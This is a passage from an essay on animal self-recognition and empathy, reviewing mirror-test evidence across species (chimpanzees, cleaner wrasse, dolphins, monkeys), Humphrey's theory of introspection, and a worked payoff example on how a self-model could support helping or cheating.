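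### Yamamoto's three separable abilities

Shinya Yamamoto's 2017 combination model is built on the idea that the abilities behind care can occur separately, so a species need not acquire them in a fixed order. As Newen and colleagues describe it, the model divides empathy into matching another's state, understanding the other, and prosociality. Any one of these counts as a form of empathy, and full-blown empathy combines all three.

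Yamamoto's model fits the animal evidence better than the nested layers of the Russian doll model, because it allows for all three of these cases. A vole matches its stressed partner's state and acts to its partner's benefit, but shows little sign of working out what its partner thinks. A chimpanzee that knows what a rival can see may understand the rival without being prosocial towards it. A marmoset can give food without matching anyone's feelings.

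Newen and colleagues object that the model's definition of empathy is too broad. Ants help other ants, but rigidly and without registering how the other ants feel. A man might bring a lonely neighbour her favourite meal only because he is practising for a cooking competition and wants her opinion. Neither act is a response to another's feelings. Newen and colleagues therefore require an animal to register the other's emotional state and to act because of it.

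This is a good reason not to call every helpful act empathy, but it doesn't show that the three abilities depend on one another. Newen and colleagues' own ratings suggest that an animal can have much more of one than another. On a scale from 0 to 4, rats score 2.4 for social coordination, which includes helping and consoling, but only 0.4 for perspective-taking. The gap may shrink with more research, because an ability scores zero if no study has found it, even if nobody has looked. But rats would need to score much higher on perspective-taking before their helping could plausibly depend on it.

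### Contagion, company or a simple self–other distinction

Gallup could accept all these results and still deny that any of them shows sympathy. The rats may be relieving their own distress or seeking company. The voles may also be calming themselves when they groom a stressed partner, since voles that watched one through a barrier had raised corticosterone, but those that could touch and groom it did not. Newen and colleagues make the same point about consolation in general, but still treat it as a useful sign of social coordination.

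Some evidence counts against this interpretation. If voles groomed simply because they felt stressed, the shocked voles should also have groomed their partners more. They did not, although they too showed signs of anxiety. Burkett and colleagues call this self–other differentiation, because the response depended on whose stress it was. *Paraventricular thalamic nucleus plays a critical role in consolation and anxious behaviors* makes a similar claim about mice that groom companions after surgery.

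Defenders of the precondition view have a better reply, because Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues describe separating one's own emotional state from another's as crucial to empathic concern. If voles and rats can do this, they may already have a basic self-model, and their helping would fit the view that care requires one.

But an animal can direct help at the right partner without a model of its own states. A vole could notice that its partner smells or moves differently and groom it without registering its own distress. To show that the vole has a self-model, researchers would need evidence that it uses information about its own condition to guide its behaviour. The shocked voles' failure to groom more is at best indirect evidence of this, since pain and fear might have suppressed grooming.

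The reply also makes the precondition view less informative, because if a vole's self–other distinction is enough for concern, passing the mirror test no longer distinguishes animals that can console from those that can't. This is hard to reconcile with Gallup's all-or-nothing view of self-awareness but fits de Waal's graded account. De Waal also co-authored the vole study, which concluded that consolation "does not require advanced cognitive capacities".

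## The view that a self-model serves rivalry as readily as care

If voles can console each other with little or no self-knowledge, a self-model may matter for something other than concern. On a third view, it helps an agent predict what others will do. The agent can use those predictions to help others or to cheat them, depending on whether it cares about them.

Gallup's own theory allows self-awareness to serve both care and rivalry. Gallup and colleagues expect it to bring "introspectively based social strategies", including gratitude and sympathy as well as grudging and intentional deception. All of these depend on the same inference from one's own mind to another's, which is equally suited to either use.

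### Humphrey's natural psychologists

In *The social function of intellect*, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey (1976) gave an evolutionary reason to expect both care and rivalry. He asked why apes can solve hard reasoning problems in the laboratory when, in the wild, they find food mostly by trial and error or by copying others. He suggested that they need the extra intelligence for dealing with one another. Each member of a group gains from keeping the group together, partly because the young learn from experienced adults, but also from "exploiting and out-manoeuvring others". Humphrey compared this to chess, where a player has to plan for several possible replies to each move.

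Humphrey later argued that introspection evolved as a short cut for predicting other people. In *Consciousness* (Humphrey, 1982), he imagines two kinds of early human. The first predicts people from the outside, noticing, for example, that they tend to go to the larder about five hours after eating. The second has felt hungry on the way to the larder, and assumes that other people who go there are hungry too. The second kind needs fewer observations to make good predictions, so Humphrey thought natural selection would favour it. In a lecture, *The uses of consciousness* (Humphrey, 1987), he said that reading other minds by reading one's own opened the way "to sympathy, compassion, trust, deviousness, double-crossing".

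This short cut works only if other minds resemble one's own. Humphrey gives the example of someone who wants more pain rather than less. You would predict that person's behaviour wrongly if you went by your own experience. He thinks such cases are too rare among humans to matter, because people share nearly all their genes and have similar brains. A self-model should therefore be more useful for predicting members of one's own species than for predicting other animals.

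Humphrey called his account a "Just-So story" and had no new experiments to support it. He also doubted that it applied to many other species. In 1987 he credited great apes with some of this insight, placed dogs "on the edge of it" and thought most animals had no use for it. He accepted that an animal can also predict others well just by watching them. This makes his idea hard to test, because an animal may outwit a rival by drawing only on what it has seen other animals do.

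### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how the same self-model could make one agent kinder and another more dishonest. Suppose an agent chooses whatever maximises its own payoff plus *w* times another agent's payoff, where *w* measures how much it cares about the other agent. At *w* = 0 it is indifferent to the other agent, and at *w* = 1 it values both payoffs equally.

Helping takes 2 units from the agent and gives the other 10 if the other is in need. If the agent thinks the probability of need is *p*, the expected value of helping is 10*wp* − 2, where *w* is the weight the agent gives to the other's gain.

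The agent gains 3 from stealing if nobody sees and loses 5 if somebody does. The victim of a successful theft loses 8, which the agent weights by *w*. If the agent thinks the probability of going unseen is *q*, the expected value of stealing is 3*q* − 5(1 − *q*) − 8*wq*, or 8*q*(1 − *w*) − 5. Doing nothing is worth 0, so the agent helps or steals only when the expected value of doing so is above 0.

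Now suppose the other really is in need and nobody is looking. Without a self-model, the agent is unsure of both and puts *p* at 0.3 and *q* at 0.5. With a self-model, it judges the situation better and puts both at 0.9.

| Weight on the other's payoff | Value of helping, without and with a self-model | Value of stealing, without and with a self-model | Effect of the self-model |
|---|---|---|---|
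| *w* = 0.5 | −0.5, then 2.5 | −3, then −1.4 | The agent starts to help |
| *w* = 0.25 | −1.25, then 0.25 | −2, then 0.4 | The agent starts to help and to steal |
| *w* = 0 | −2, then −2 | −1, then 2.2 | The agent starts to steal |

The agent with *w* = 0.5 helps whenever *p* is above 0.4. It never steals, because *q* would have to be above 1.25, and no probability is above 1. The agent with *w* = 0 steals whenever *q* is above 0.625 and never helps. The agent in between starts to do both, much as we would expect from Gallup's list.

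A better self-model would not always raise *p* and *q*. It should lower *p* when the other does not need help, so that the agent does not waste its help. It should also lower *q* when somebody is watching, which would discourage the agent from stealing. So even a wholly selfish agent might behave better when others can see it.

The example assumes that a self-model changes what the agent believes but does not change *w*. De Waal would dispute this, because in his account recognising that a feeling started with someone else can turn personal distress into concern, which amounts to raising *w*. If the tool view is right, improving an agent's self-model should make it better at pursuing whatever aims it already has.

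### Cleaner wrasse that cheat their clients

The cleaner wrasse is a small reef fish that eats parasites off other fish, known as its clients. It is a useful test case because 37 of the 38 wrasse given a mark resembling a parasite have passed the mark test, according to Kohda and colleagues. It also has a strong temptation to cheat, because it would rather eat a client's protective mucus than the parasites. A client jolts when a wrasse bites it.

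*Reputation management promotes strategic adjustment of service quality in cleaner wrasse* (Binning, Rey and colleagues, 2017) describes how clients discourage this. Clients that visit several cleaners switch to another one, and clients that live nearby chase the offender. Visitors also watch how a wrasse treats its current client before they approach. Many wrasse therefore cooperate more when other clients are watching. Some also stroke small local clients with their fins, which attracts larger clients that the wrasse then bite.

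Binning and colleagues looked for what triggers this luring. They injected wrasse from two reefs with either salt water or cortisol, a stress hormone that simulates a need for energy. One reef was busier, with about three times as many client fish as the other. Among wrasse from the busy reef, those given cortisol stroked small clients more often than those given salt water, and they made large clients jolt more than small ones. Wrasse from the quiet reef responded to cortisol by cheating more, especially on small clients.

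The busy-reef wrasse produced this pattern mainly by biting small clients less, so it isn't clear that the large clients were any worse off than usual. But both groups belong to a species that passes the mark test, and only one adjusted its cheating this way. Fish on a busy reef have more chances to learn that clients are watching, which could explain the difference without self-knowledge. *Juvenile cleaner fish can socially learn the consequences of cheating* reports that young wrasse do learn about cheating from adults. With only two reefs, some other difference between them could also be responsible.

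A wrasse might also cheat more when it knows that its partner can't see. Males and females often clean the same client together, and if the female bites the client, it leaves and the male may chase and bite her. McAuliffe, Drayton and colleagues (2021), in *Cleaner fish are sensitive to what their partners can and cannot see*, recreated this situation with 12 pairs. They gave each female a plate with 12 pieces of flake and two of prawn, which wrasse prefer. When she cheated by eating prawn, they took the plate away and let the male in. Females ate an average of 4.5 pieces of flake before cheating when the male was behind a clear partition, but only 3.6 when it was opaque. The females that adjusted most tended to have the most punitive partners.

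An opaque partition also hides the male from the female, so she may have cheated sooner simply because he seemed to be gone. In a second experiment, females from 11 pairs chose whether to feed behind a clear or an opaque barrier. In the first 12 trials, they preferred the opaque barrier when the male could otherwise see them, as they would if they were planning to hide. In the next 12, this preference reversed. Males had punished females more for feeding behind the opaque barrier, whether or not the males could see them, so the females may have learned that hiding led to more punishment.

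These experiments show that wrasse use information about others to get away with cheating, though the evidence that they represent what a partner sees is fragile. The experiments don't show that wrasse also use information about themselves, because a female could follow a rule such as "eat prawn when the male is out of sight" without a model of her own states.

### Chimpanzees that hide what they are doing

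Chimpanzees also conceal things from competitors. In *Chimpanzees deceive a human competitor by hiding* (Hare, Call and Tomasello, 2006), eight chimpanzees competed with a human for food in three new tasks. From their first trials, they chose to approach the food by a route the human could not see. They can't have learned this during the experiment, but they may have been applying rules learned over years of competing with other chimpanzees.

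*Chimpanzees strategically manipulate what others can see* (2015) compared how chimpanzees treated a competitor and a cooperator. The chimpanzees left more food covered when they expected a competitor. They also uncovered less food when a competitor was already at the hiding place. They withheld information in these ways, but they did not cover food that was already visible.

Of the animal cases, this one comes closest to showing the same ability used in both rivalry and cooperation. But the chimpanzees seem to have revealed food to the cooperator because doing so increased their own payoff. In the worked example, an agent with *w* = 0 would also share information with a partner if it benefited from doing so, so this kind of cooperation is not evidence of sympathetic concern.

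### Psychopathy

Psychopathy, a personality disorder marked by callousness and a lack of guilt, is the clearest case of understanding without concern. In terms of the worked example, people with psychopathy who read others well can estimate *p* and *q* accurately but have a *w* close to zero.

Newen and colleagues describe brain research that may help explain how someone can be good at taking another person's perspective but weak at reacting emotionally to that person's state, or the reverse. The emotional reaction involves areas such as the insula and the brainstem, whereas perspective-taking relies more on other areas, including the inferior frontal gyrus. They add that researchers have not agreed on how many kinds of empathy there are in the brain, and that the areas involved are also involved in many other functions.

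But psychopathy is only weak evidence about self-models, because a person can learn to read others without looking inward. Someone who seldom feels guilt has little experience of it to draw on, but can still notice how guilty people behave and take advantage of them. Such a manipulator would resemble Humphrey's outside observer more than his introspectionist.

### Is it self-knowledge or general cleverness?

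An animal may deceive others because it is good at learning and planning in general, with no help from self-knowledge. Records of deception in the wild give mixed evidence on whether self-knowledge matters. *Cognitive Evolution in Primates* compares reports of tactical deception across primates, adjusted for how much researchers have studied each group. Reports are unusually frequent for chimpanzees and bonobos, but also for baboons, which Gallup and colleagues count among the monkeys that have not shown self-recognition.

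Binning and colleagues retell a well-known anecdote in which a young baboon near adults with food screamed as if one of them had attacked it. Its mother chased the supposed attacker, who dropped the food, and the young baboon ate it. Gallup could reply that the baboon had no idea what its mother believed and had only learned that screaming sometimes leads to food. The catalogue gives him some support, since the records that suggest an understanding of others' intentions come mostly from great apes. But he would find it harder to explain an experiment, cited by McAuliffe and colleagues, in which rhesus monkeys stole more from a person whose face was behind a barrier than from one whose body was. Rhesus monkeys fail the mark test, and Gallup and colleagues think monkeys can't take account of what others know.

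A better test would change what an animal knows about itself without changing its general intelligence. Kobayashi, Kohda and colleagues came close to this with 15 wrasse in *Cleaner fish with mirror self-recognition capacity precisely realize their body size* (2024). Larger wrasse usually win fights, so a wrasse that knows its own size can avoid rivals it would lose to. The researchers showed each fish photographs of unfamiliar wrasse that were 10% larger than it, the same size or 10% smaller. Eight of the fish then lived with a mirror for a week and seven did not, after which all 15 saw a new set of photographs.

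At first the fish threatened photographs of every size. After a week with the mirror, the eight fish made shorter threats towards the larger and same-sized rivals than towards the smaller ones. The seven without a mirror remained as aggressive as before. When shown a larger rival, the mirror fish also swam back and forth between the photograph and the mirror, as if to check their own size. A partition kept them from seeing both at once, so they had to remember one while looking at the other.

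The two groups were the same species and about the same size, so a difference in intelligence is unlikely to explain the result. Familiarity might explain it, because a fish that has spent a week looking at a wrasse in a mirror could lose interest in threatening any wrasse. That would reduce its threats towards rivals of all sizes, so the important finding is that the mirror fish distinguished between sizes, which comes from an analysis of the mirror group alone. In the analysis of both groups together, the mirror reduced aggression but did not detectably change how the fish responded to size. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that large differences between individual fish may have hidden this effect.

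If the result holds up, it is the best evidence in this section that a self-model itself affects how an animal treats rivals. The mirror fish backed off from opponents that might hurt them but kept threatening weaker ones. This is self-protection, and it requires no concern for the rival. Researchers also look for self-protection in language models.

A second kind of experiment tests whether an animal uses its own experience to judge what another can see. In *The goggles experiment*, Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2015) first let chimpanzees discover whether an object was see-through or opaque. In the test, the object always looked opaque to the chimpanzee, but a human experimenter looked at it from a position where it might be see-through. The experimenter's behaviour gave no clue, so the chimpanzee could work out what the human saw only from its earlier experience. The chimpanzees succeeded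 when competing with the human, which gave them a strong reason to try.

*Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* applied the same idea to false beliefs. Some apes learned that a barrier was opaque, and others that it was see-through. They all then watched a video in which a person saw someone hide an object and went behind the barrier, and the object was then moved and taken away. The apes' own experience of the barrier affected where they expected the person to search. Because both groups saw the same video, a rule about the person's behaviour can't explain the difference, and neither can general intelligence if the two groups were equally clever.

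These results fit Humphrey's introspectionist better than his outside observer. But an ape might have learned that the barrier blocks the view without thinking about its own seeing. Neither the wrasse nor the apes in these experiments had a chance to help anyone, so the results support the claim that self-knowledge is useful against a rival but don't show whether it would make an animal more helpful to a companion it cares about.

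## What the mirror test shows, species by species

Researchers need to know which animals have a self-model before they can use animals to test any of the three views. For most species, the main evidence is the mark test. Few species have passed it, most samples are small, and researchers dispute almost every result outside the great apes.

The table gives the main results. Its figures for apes, elephants, dolphins and magpies come from a tally in *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish*, which rounds its percentages.

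| Species | Animals tested | Result | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 97 | About 40% passed | Why most individuals fail |
| Orangutan | 6 | About 50% passed | The sample is small |
| Gorilla | 15 | About 30% passed | Whether failures reflect averted gaze or a missing ability |
| Rhesus monkey | 2 with head implants | Both failed, but used mirrors to groom around their implants | Whether feeling the implant explains the grooming |
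| Bottlenose dolphin | 4 | All passed | Dolphins can't touch the mark |
| Beluga whale | 2 | One passed a single test | She failed her other tests |
| Asian elephant | 3 | One passed | The sample is small |
| Eurasian magpie | 5 | Two passed | A replication in 2020 failed |
| Cleaner wrasse | 38 with a brown mark | 37 passed | Whether scraping the throat shows self-recognition |

### Apes and monkeys

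Unlike the chimpanzees, the stump-tailed, rhesus and cynomolgus macaques in Gallup's 1970 experiment kept treating their reflections as other monkeys. According to Gallup and colleagues, none of the macaques used the mirror to examine its own body or the mark, even after three weeks. Two chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror also ignored their marks during 30 minutes in front of one. This suggests the other chimpanzees had learned something about their reflections during their ten days with the mirror.

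Other researchers have since given monkeys years of experience with mirrors, started them at a young age, and varied the size and angle of the mirrors. Gallup and colleagues find none of the positive reports convincing. In 1995, for example, Marc Hauser and others dyed the white hair tufts of cotton-top tamarins and reported that the monkeys recognised themselves. Gallup and colleagues reviewed the videotapes and concluded that the tamarins never touched the dyed hair. Hauser's team later failed to repeat the result.

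Among the apes, gorillas are the most disputed case. Koko, a gorilla raised by people, passed the test, but many others failed. Kohda and colleagues favour the explanation that gorillas normally avoid looking at each other's faces, and that Koko never acquired this habit. Daniel Povinelli suggested instead that long contact with humans gave Koko neural connections that most gorillas never develop. If the first explanation is right, ordinary gorillas may recognise themselves even though they fail the test, whereas most of them can't if Povinelli is right.

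Murray, Anderson and Gallup (2022), in *Mirror self-recognition in gorillas (Gorilla gorilla gorilla)*, scored every published gorilla study on 15 points of method. The studies with the clearest positive results tended to use marks the gorilla could not see directly, control for touch and smell, and test animals at least five years old. These are features of careful experiments, so poor method is unlikely to explain all the passes.

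Rhesus monkeys fail the standard mark test, but some use mirrors in ways that look like self-recognition. Rajala, Reininger and colleagues (2010), in *Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) Do Recognize Themselves in the Mirror*, noticed two monkeys holding up mirrors while grooming around the brain-recording implants in their heads. Both had failed the mark test. The researchers then gave five monkeys with implants a mirror on some days and the same mirror covered in black plastic on others. When the mirror was uncovered, the monkeys touched otherwise unseen parts of their bodies nearly ten times as often. Monkeys without implants did not seem to use mirrors this way.

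Rajala and colleagues think the implant acted as a "super mark", noticeable enough to overcome the monkeys' lack of interest or reluctance to look at a face. In *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness* (2019), de Waal replies that a monkey can also feel an implant, and that it may need to feel and see something at the same time before it connects the image with its own body. But the monkeys also used the mirror to look at their genitals, and one did so after surgeons had removed his implant. Even if feeling the implant helped them make the connection, they could then extend it to other parts of the body.

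Other researchers have trained monkeys to make the connection by shining an irritating laser on the monkeys' faces in front of a mirror and rewarding them with food. After thousands of trials, the monkeys touched dye marks on their own faces. De Waal objects that they also touched marks on walls and on other monkeys, and compares them to a monkey that has learned to type a line of Shakespeare. In a 2017 paper, Chang and others described monkeys' self-recognition as "spontaneous" even though the monkeys had first learned to match positions they felt with positions they saw in a mirror. These experiments are better evidence of what monkeys can learn than of what they understand without training.

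Gallup and colleagues make the same objection to a 1981 experiment that trained pigeons to peck at marks on their own bodies. The pigeons did not go on to preen themselves in the mirror, as they might have if they had understood what it showed.

### Elephants, whales, birds, horses and mice

Dolphins can't touch a mark, but de Waal accepts the evidence from them, partly because experimenters marked several different places and partly because the dolphins did things at the mirror that they never did elsewhere.

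The evidence from belugas is weaker. Mildener and colleagues analysed recordings from 2001 of four whales at the New York Aquarium. Two showed little interest in the mirror. The other two blew bubbles and bit them, rolled over and stretched their necks in front of the mirror, so the researchers gave both mark tests. Natasha, an adult, passed one of the 13 tests they could analyse, and her daughter Maris passed none.

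In the test that Natasha passed, the mark was behind her right ear. She turned that side to the mirror for 85% of her time at the mirror, compared with 35% before she was marked. She did not do this with invisible sham marks. But one pass in so many tests could be luck, and the coders did not always judge the whale's behaviour blind, because the mark was sometimes visible on the recordings. Mildener and colleagues point out that chimpanzees also lose interest in repeated tests, but Natasha passed her third test, not her first.

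Among birds, two of five magpies passed in 2008. Kohda and colleagues cite the 2020 replication, which, according to its title, "does not provide evidence of self-recognition". Indian house crows have also passed, but ravens and several parrots have not. In a 2023 comparison of three species of corvid, the family that includes crows and magpies, the birds seemed to check whether the image moved with them but did not go on to pass. Corvids are often wary of new objects, so some may never explore a mirror enough to learn how it works. *Roosters do not warn the bird in the mirror* lists nutcrackers, another corvid, with zebra finches and pigeons as species that seem to understand mirrors only partly.

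*If horses had toes* reports self-recognition in horses, based on group-level results. Such results can show that horses respond differently to a visible mark on average, but not which individuals recognise themselves.

Mice groom a mark on their foreheads when they can see a mirror, according to *Can mirror self-recognition in mice unpack the neural underpinnings of self-awareness?* (2024), a commentary on experiments by Yokose and others. The experimenters attribute this partly to the mice combining sight with touch. Mice may therefore resemble the implanted monkeys more than chimpanzees, which respond to a mark they can't feel.

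### The cleaner wrasse

The cleaner wrasse has the highest pass rate of any species with a large sample, and it is also the most disputed case. In *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications* (2019), Kohda, Hotta and colleagues gave ten wild-caught fish a mirror. Seven attacked the reflection at first, but over the next few days they stopped fighting and began to dart along the glass, swim upside down and make other odd movements. These movements peaked at about 36 an hour.

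The researchers then injected a small brown mark under the skin of eight fish, four of them on the throat, where a wrasse can see it only in a mirror. Three of these four scraped their throats on a rock, 37 times in all. None scraped its throat when the mark was transparent or when the mirror was covered.

De Waal raised two objections. Wrasse specialize in spotting parasites, so a fish might scrape itself after mistaking its reflection for another fish with a parasite. The injection may also have irritated the skin, in which case the wrasse, like the implanted monkeys, were responding to a mark they could feel.

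*Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish* reports a series of experiments designed to answer these and other objections:

| Experiment | Fish | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat of the original test | 8 | All scraped, but only with the mirror |
| Blue, green and brown marks on the same fish | 6 | None scraped at blue or green; all scraped at brown |
| Brown mark about 3 mm deep | 6 | They scraped about equally often with and without the mirror |
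| Marked fish that could see a marked neighbour | 6 | None scraped |
| Mirror moved to the other end of the tank | 6 | None attacked the reflection |

The deep marks show that wrasse scrape a mark that hurts or itches whether or not there is a mirror. A shallow mark might still cause a faint sensation that makes the fish scrape only when it also sees a mark. But the fish ignored blue and green marks, which should feel much the same as brown ones. Marked fish also did not scrape when they saw a parasite-like mark on a neighbour. To keep this explanation, a critic would have to say that the fish responds to a faint sensation only when it sees the mark on its own reflection, which already requires it to treat that reflection differently from another fish.

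Kohda and colleagues count 37 passes among 38 fish, but they exclude fish that had never seen a mirror before being marked. In the 2022 experiments, five of nine such fish scraped themselves within two hours, though less often than fish that already knew mirrors.

#### Photographs

A photograph doesn't move, so a fish can't recognise itself in one by checking whether the image moves when it does. *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans* proposes photographs as a test for species that are unsuited to the mirror test. Kohda and colleagues report that, after passing the mark test, cleaner wrasse attacked photographs of strangers but not of themselves. The researchers then made composite photographs, combining the heads and bodies of different fish. The wrasse attacked pictures with a stranger's face, regardless of whose body it was on, but didn't attack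 pictures with their own face.

To test whether familiarity alone might stop a fish from attacking its own picture, as territorial fish tolerate a familiar neighbour, the researchers showed unmarked wrasse some photographs with a brown mark painted on the throat. The fish scraped their own throats only if they had experience with a mirror and the photograph was of themselves, not of a stranger. Familiarity doesn't easily explain this, because the fish in the 2022 neighbour experiment had lived beside each other for several days and had largely stopped fighting, yet they did not scrape when they saw a mark on their neighbour.

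#### How quickly wrasse recognise themselves

Most researchers give an animal days or weeks with a mirror before marking it, so they can't tell when it began to recognise itself. In *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish*, Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) instead marked nine wrasse that had never seen a mirror, then uncovered a mirror the next morning. Seven attacked the reflection, for between half a minute and about half an hour. All nine then approached it, leaned or lined up with it and seemed to watch it. Six scraped their throats within two hours of first seeing the mirror, the quickest after about 30 minutes. These six began scraping only after they had stopped the checking movements.

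Sogawa and colleagues conclude that the fish were self-aware before they saw the mirror, because associative learning would have taken longer. But animals can learn some associations from a single experience, and half an hour in front of a mirror gives a fish many chances to see its movements copied. The 2022 paper interpreted similar results more cautiously. It used a criterion from Gallup and Anderson that animals new to mirrors should not pass at once, and it acknowledged that fast scraping could count for or against self-recognition.

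The new study also had a short baseline, since the researchers watched the marked fish for only 20 minutes before uncovering the mirror. In the 2022 experiments, fish that were new to mirrors scraped less than once an hour on average, so 20 minutes might pass without a scrape even if the mark was irritating. The best evidence against irritation is still that 14 fish tested earlier never scraped during two hours with a brown mark and no mirror.

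On the third and fourth days, three fish carried pieces of shrimp upwards, dropped them near the glass and followed them down while watching the reflection. This is harder to explain as irritation. Sogawa and colleagues think the fish were finding out how the mirror works, and they now interpret much of the odd swimming in the earlier studies the same way. Researchers had taken that swimming as the fish checking whether the image was itself, but the new timing suggests that the fish had already worked that out.

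### What passing may show

Heyes suggested that species differ on the test because some touch their faces more than others. She also thought that chimpanzees might touch their faces more as an anaesthetic wears off. Gallup and colleagues answer that recovery from an anaesthetic should produce a gradual rise in touching, but chimpanzees touch the marks most just after the mirror appears and then lose interest. Some chimpanzees have also passed after experimenters marked them without an anaesthetic. These replies are convincing about chimpanzees, but they leave open the harder question of what a chimpanzee knows when it reaches for the mark.

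Gallup thinks that an animal that passes the mirror test has a concept of itself. Mitchell's alternative, which Morin also defends, is that the animal matches the movements it feels with the movements it sees. For example, a chimpanzee raises its arm and sees the image raise an arm at the same moment. On this account, after enough matches, the chimpanzee can use the image to guide its hand to places on its own body, including a marked brow.

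Wrasse recognised themselves in photographs, and Khvatov cites a 2017 paper reporting that chimpanzees recognise their own image even after a delay. Both findings count against movement matching, which predicts that recognition should fail when the image does not move with the animal. Kohda and colleagues argue that wrasse store a mental image of their own faces, and they point out in support that many fish identify other individuals by their faces.

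The wrasse responded to photographs of themselves only after they had used a mirror. They may have learned that the fish in the mirror was their own body by matching its movements to theirs, and then remembered its face. That memory would explain how they could recognise themselves in a still photograph. As Morin argued in his reply to the photograph experiments, having an image of one's face does not amount to having access to one's emotions or goals.

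In 2019, Kohda and colleagues argued that wrasse met the criteria for passing the mirror test, but that this did not show the fish were self-aware. They thought a fish could treat its reflection as part of its body without having a theory of mind. Because of the photographs, they later concluded that wrasse have private self-awareness, but in their 2025 review they still reject the inference from self-recognition to theory of mind. So even if they are right about private self-awareness, a fish passing the test is not evidence for Gallup's claim that self-recognition brings sympathy with it.

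### Why an animal may fail

An animal that avoids eye contact may never look at its reflection long enough to learn from it. Gallup and colleagues cite experiments that used two mirrors set at an angle so that monkeys could not meet their own gaze. The monkeys made fewer social displays but did not start to inspect themselves. This suggests that averted gaze doesn't fully explain why those monkeys failed to inspect themselves, although years of avoiding faces could still have left them uninterested in the image.

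Other animals may see the mark and not care about it. Wrasse are the clearest example, because the same fish ignored blue and green marks but scraped at brown ones. If experimenters had used only blue and green, they would have concluded that wrasse can't recognise themselves. Gallup and colleagues reply that monkeys that ignore marks on their faces do respond to marks on their wrists or bellies.

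Indifference to the mark also doesn't easily explain the results of an experiment on marmosets. Researchers put a dot of chocolate cream, a favourite food, on marmosets that already knew how to use a mirror to find hidden food, and the marmosets tried to eat the dot off the mirror. Kohda and colleagues accept that the marmosets probably failed to recognise their own faces. This counts against their suggestion that any animal able to use a mirror as a tool has already recognised itself, and they concede that the two abilities may be separable.

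Many species rely more on smell or touch than on sight. Upbringing and temperament also affect mirror-test results, according to *Rethinking self-awareness* (Priestley and Wascher, 2026), a review of 89 studies of 62 species. For example, wild Atlantic spotted dolphins looked at a mirror but did not inspect themselves. Mildener and colleagues report a suggestion that life in the wild demands more of a dolphin's attention than life in an aquarium.

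Priestley and Wascher also find that researchers have tested large-brained species disproportionately often. This can make self-recognition seem to depend on a large brain. If researchers mostly test apes, dolphins, elephants and crows, most species that pass will have large brains, even if the ability doesn't require them.

### Tests by smell and body size

Dogs show little interest in mirrors but are very interested in the smell of urine. In a 2017 experiment by Alexandra Horowitz, which de Waal describes, dogs sniffed their own urine, their own urine with an unfamiliar smell added, and the unfamiliar smell alone. They paid most attention to their own altered urine. The added smell is like the mark in the mirror test, because it changes something that the dog should recognise as its own. Kohda and colleagues think wolves may pass a similar test, and Khvatov cites evidence that two species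 of snake recognise themselves by smell.

James Anderson and Gallup criticised the "olfactory mirror" in 2018. One problem is that a dog may know the smell of its own urine as the most familiar smell around without connecting it to itself. The smell test shows that a dog can tell its own odour from a changed one, but it is weaker evidence of self-recognition than the mark test, because the dog only has to sniff for longer, whereas an animal in the mark test acts on its own body.

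Other tests require an animal to take its own body into account. Elephants and dogs seem to recognise when their own body is stopping them from completing a task. Khvatov lists experiments on whether dogs, cats, ferrets, rats, crows and reedfish can judge which openings they fit through. With suitable controls, this kind of task can show a self-model without a mirror. It tests a different part of the self-model from the mark test, because an animal can know how wide it is without knowing what its face looks like.

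### How self-recognition may have evolved

Gallup holds that self-recognition arose once, in an ancestor of the great apes. De Waal calls this the "Big Bang" theory. In 2020, Gallup and Anderson still considered the evidence conclusive only for chimpanzees and, to a lesser degree, orangutans. They wanted repeated studies, ideally by different laboratories, in which a reasonable number of animals pass, and experiments that rule out other explanations. These standards are sensible, and the elephant, magpie and beluga results don't yet meet them. The wrasse results come closer, since many fish passed and the studies used a range of controls, but the same research group produced most of them.

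De Waal argues for intermediate grades of self-awareness partly because the capuchins treated their reflections differently from strangers. He also argues that every animal needs some sense of itself, because even a monkey has to know whether a branch will hold its weight. He thinks self-awareness may develop in layers, with apes at the top, and macaques and perhaps wrasse in between. Kohda and colleagues reply that nobody has explained why only a few species reached the top. Brain size can't explain why a small-brained fish has a mental image of its own face, though it once seemed to be part of the answer.

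That reply is stronger against the ranking than against gradualism. The 2022 wrasse paper agrees with de Waal that self-awareness need not be all or nothing. Wrasse might recognise their own faces as well as apes do and still know much less about themselves in other respects.

According to a third theory, self-recognition evolved separately in apes, elephants, dolphins and corvids, which all have large brains. Its supporters could include wrasse by giving more weight to social life, since wrasse live in ranked groups and deal with up to 3,000 client fish a day. But social life alone doesn't easily explain why orangutans pass the test, since they are fairly solitary.

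Kohda and colleagues propose instead that mammals, birds and bony fish inherited the basis of private self-awareness from a common ancestor. Sogawa and colleagues trace it back at least to the first bony fish, about 450 million years ago. This would explain why species as different as wrasse and chimpanzees pass, but it would also mean that most of the species that fail either have the ability and don't show it or have lost it.

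Good evidence shows that some failures are misleading, but not that most are. The theory would gain support if many of these species passed once researchers used marks that mattered to the animals. It would lose support if they kept failing such tests, as the marmosets did with chocolate marks. If its defenders treated every new failure as misleading, no mirror experiment could count against it.

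### What a result implies about a self-model

When an untrained animal repeatedly uses a mirror to find a mark it can't feel, it is using information about its own body to guide its behaviour, so it has at least a bodily self-model. A photograph test can add evidence that it remembers what it looks like. Neither result shows that it can identify its own fear or distress.

How much a species' failure shows depends partly on how many animals took the test. Suppose every member of a species can recognise itself but, as with chimpanzees, only 40% pass. If the animals' results are independent, the chance that all of them fail is about 22% for three animals, 8% for five and 0.6% for ten. Three failures are therefore weak evidence that a species lacks self-recognition, and ten are much stronger. But if the mark doesn't interest the species, the pass rate could be close to zero even when every animal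 recognises itself, and a hundred failures would still be weak evidence.

Failing the mark test is most informative when many animals have had time with the mirror, look at it readily, and respond to the same kind of mark where they can see it directly. Even then, failure is evidence against visual self-recognition, not every kind of self-model. A dog that ignores its reflection may still know its own smell and whether it can fit through a gap. So anyone who compares consolation in species that pass the test and species that fail is comparing animals known to recognise themselves by sight with a mixed group, some of which may have self-models the test can't detect.

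## Whether species that recognise themselves console others more

De Waal's version of the precondition view predicts that species that recognise themselves will typically console others, and that few other species will. Testing this requires a list of species that console, which is as hard to draw up as the list of species that pass the mirror test. A bystander may touch the loser of a fight by chance or for reasons unrelated to comfort.

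### Watching a victim after a fight

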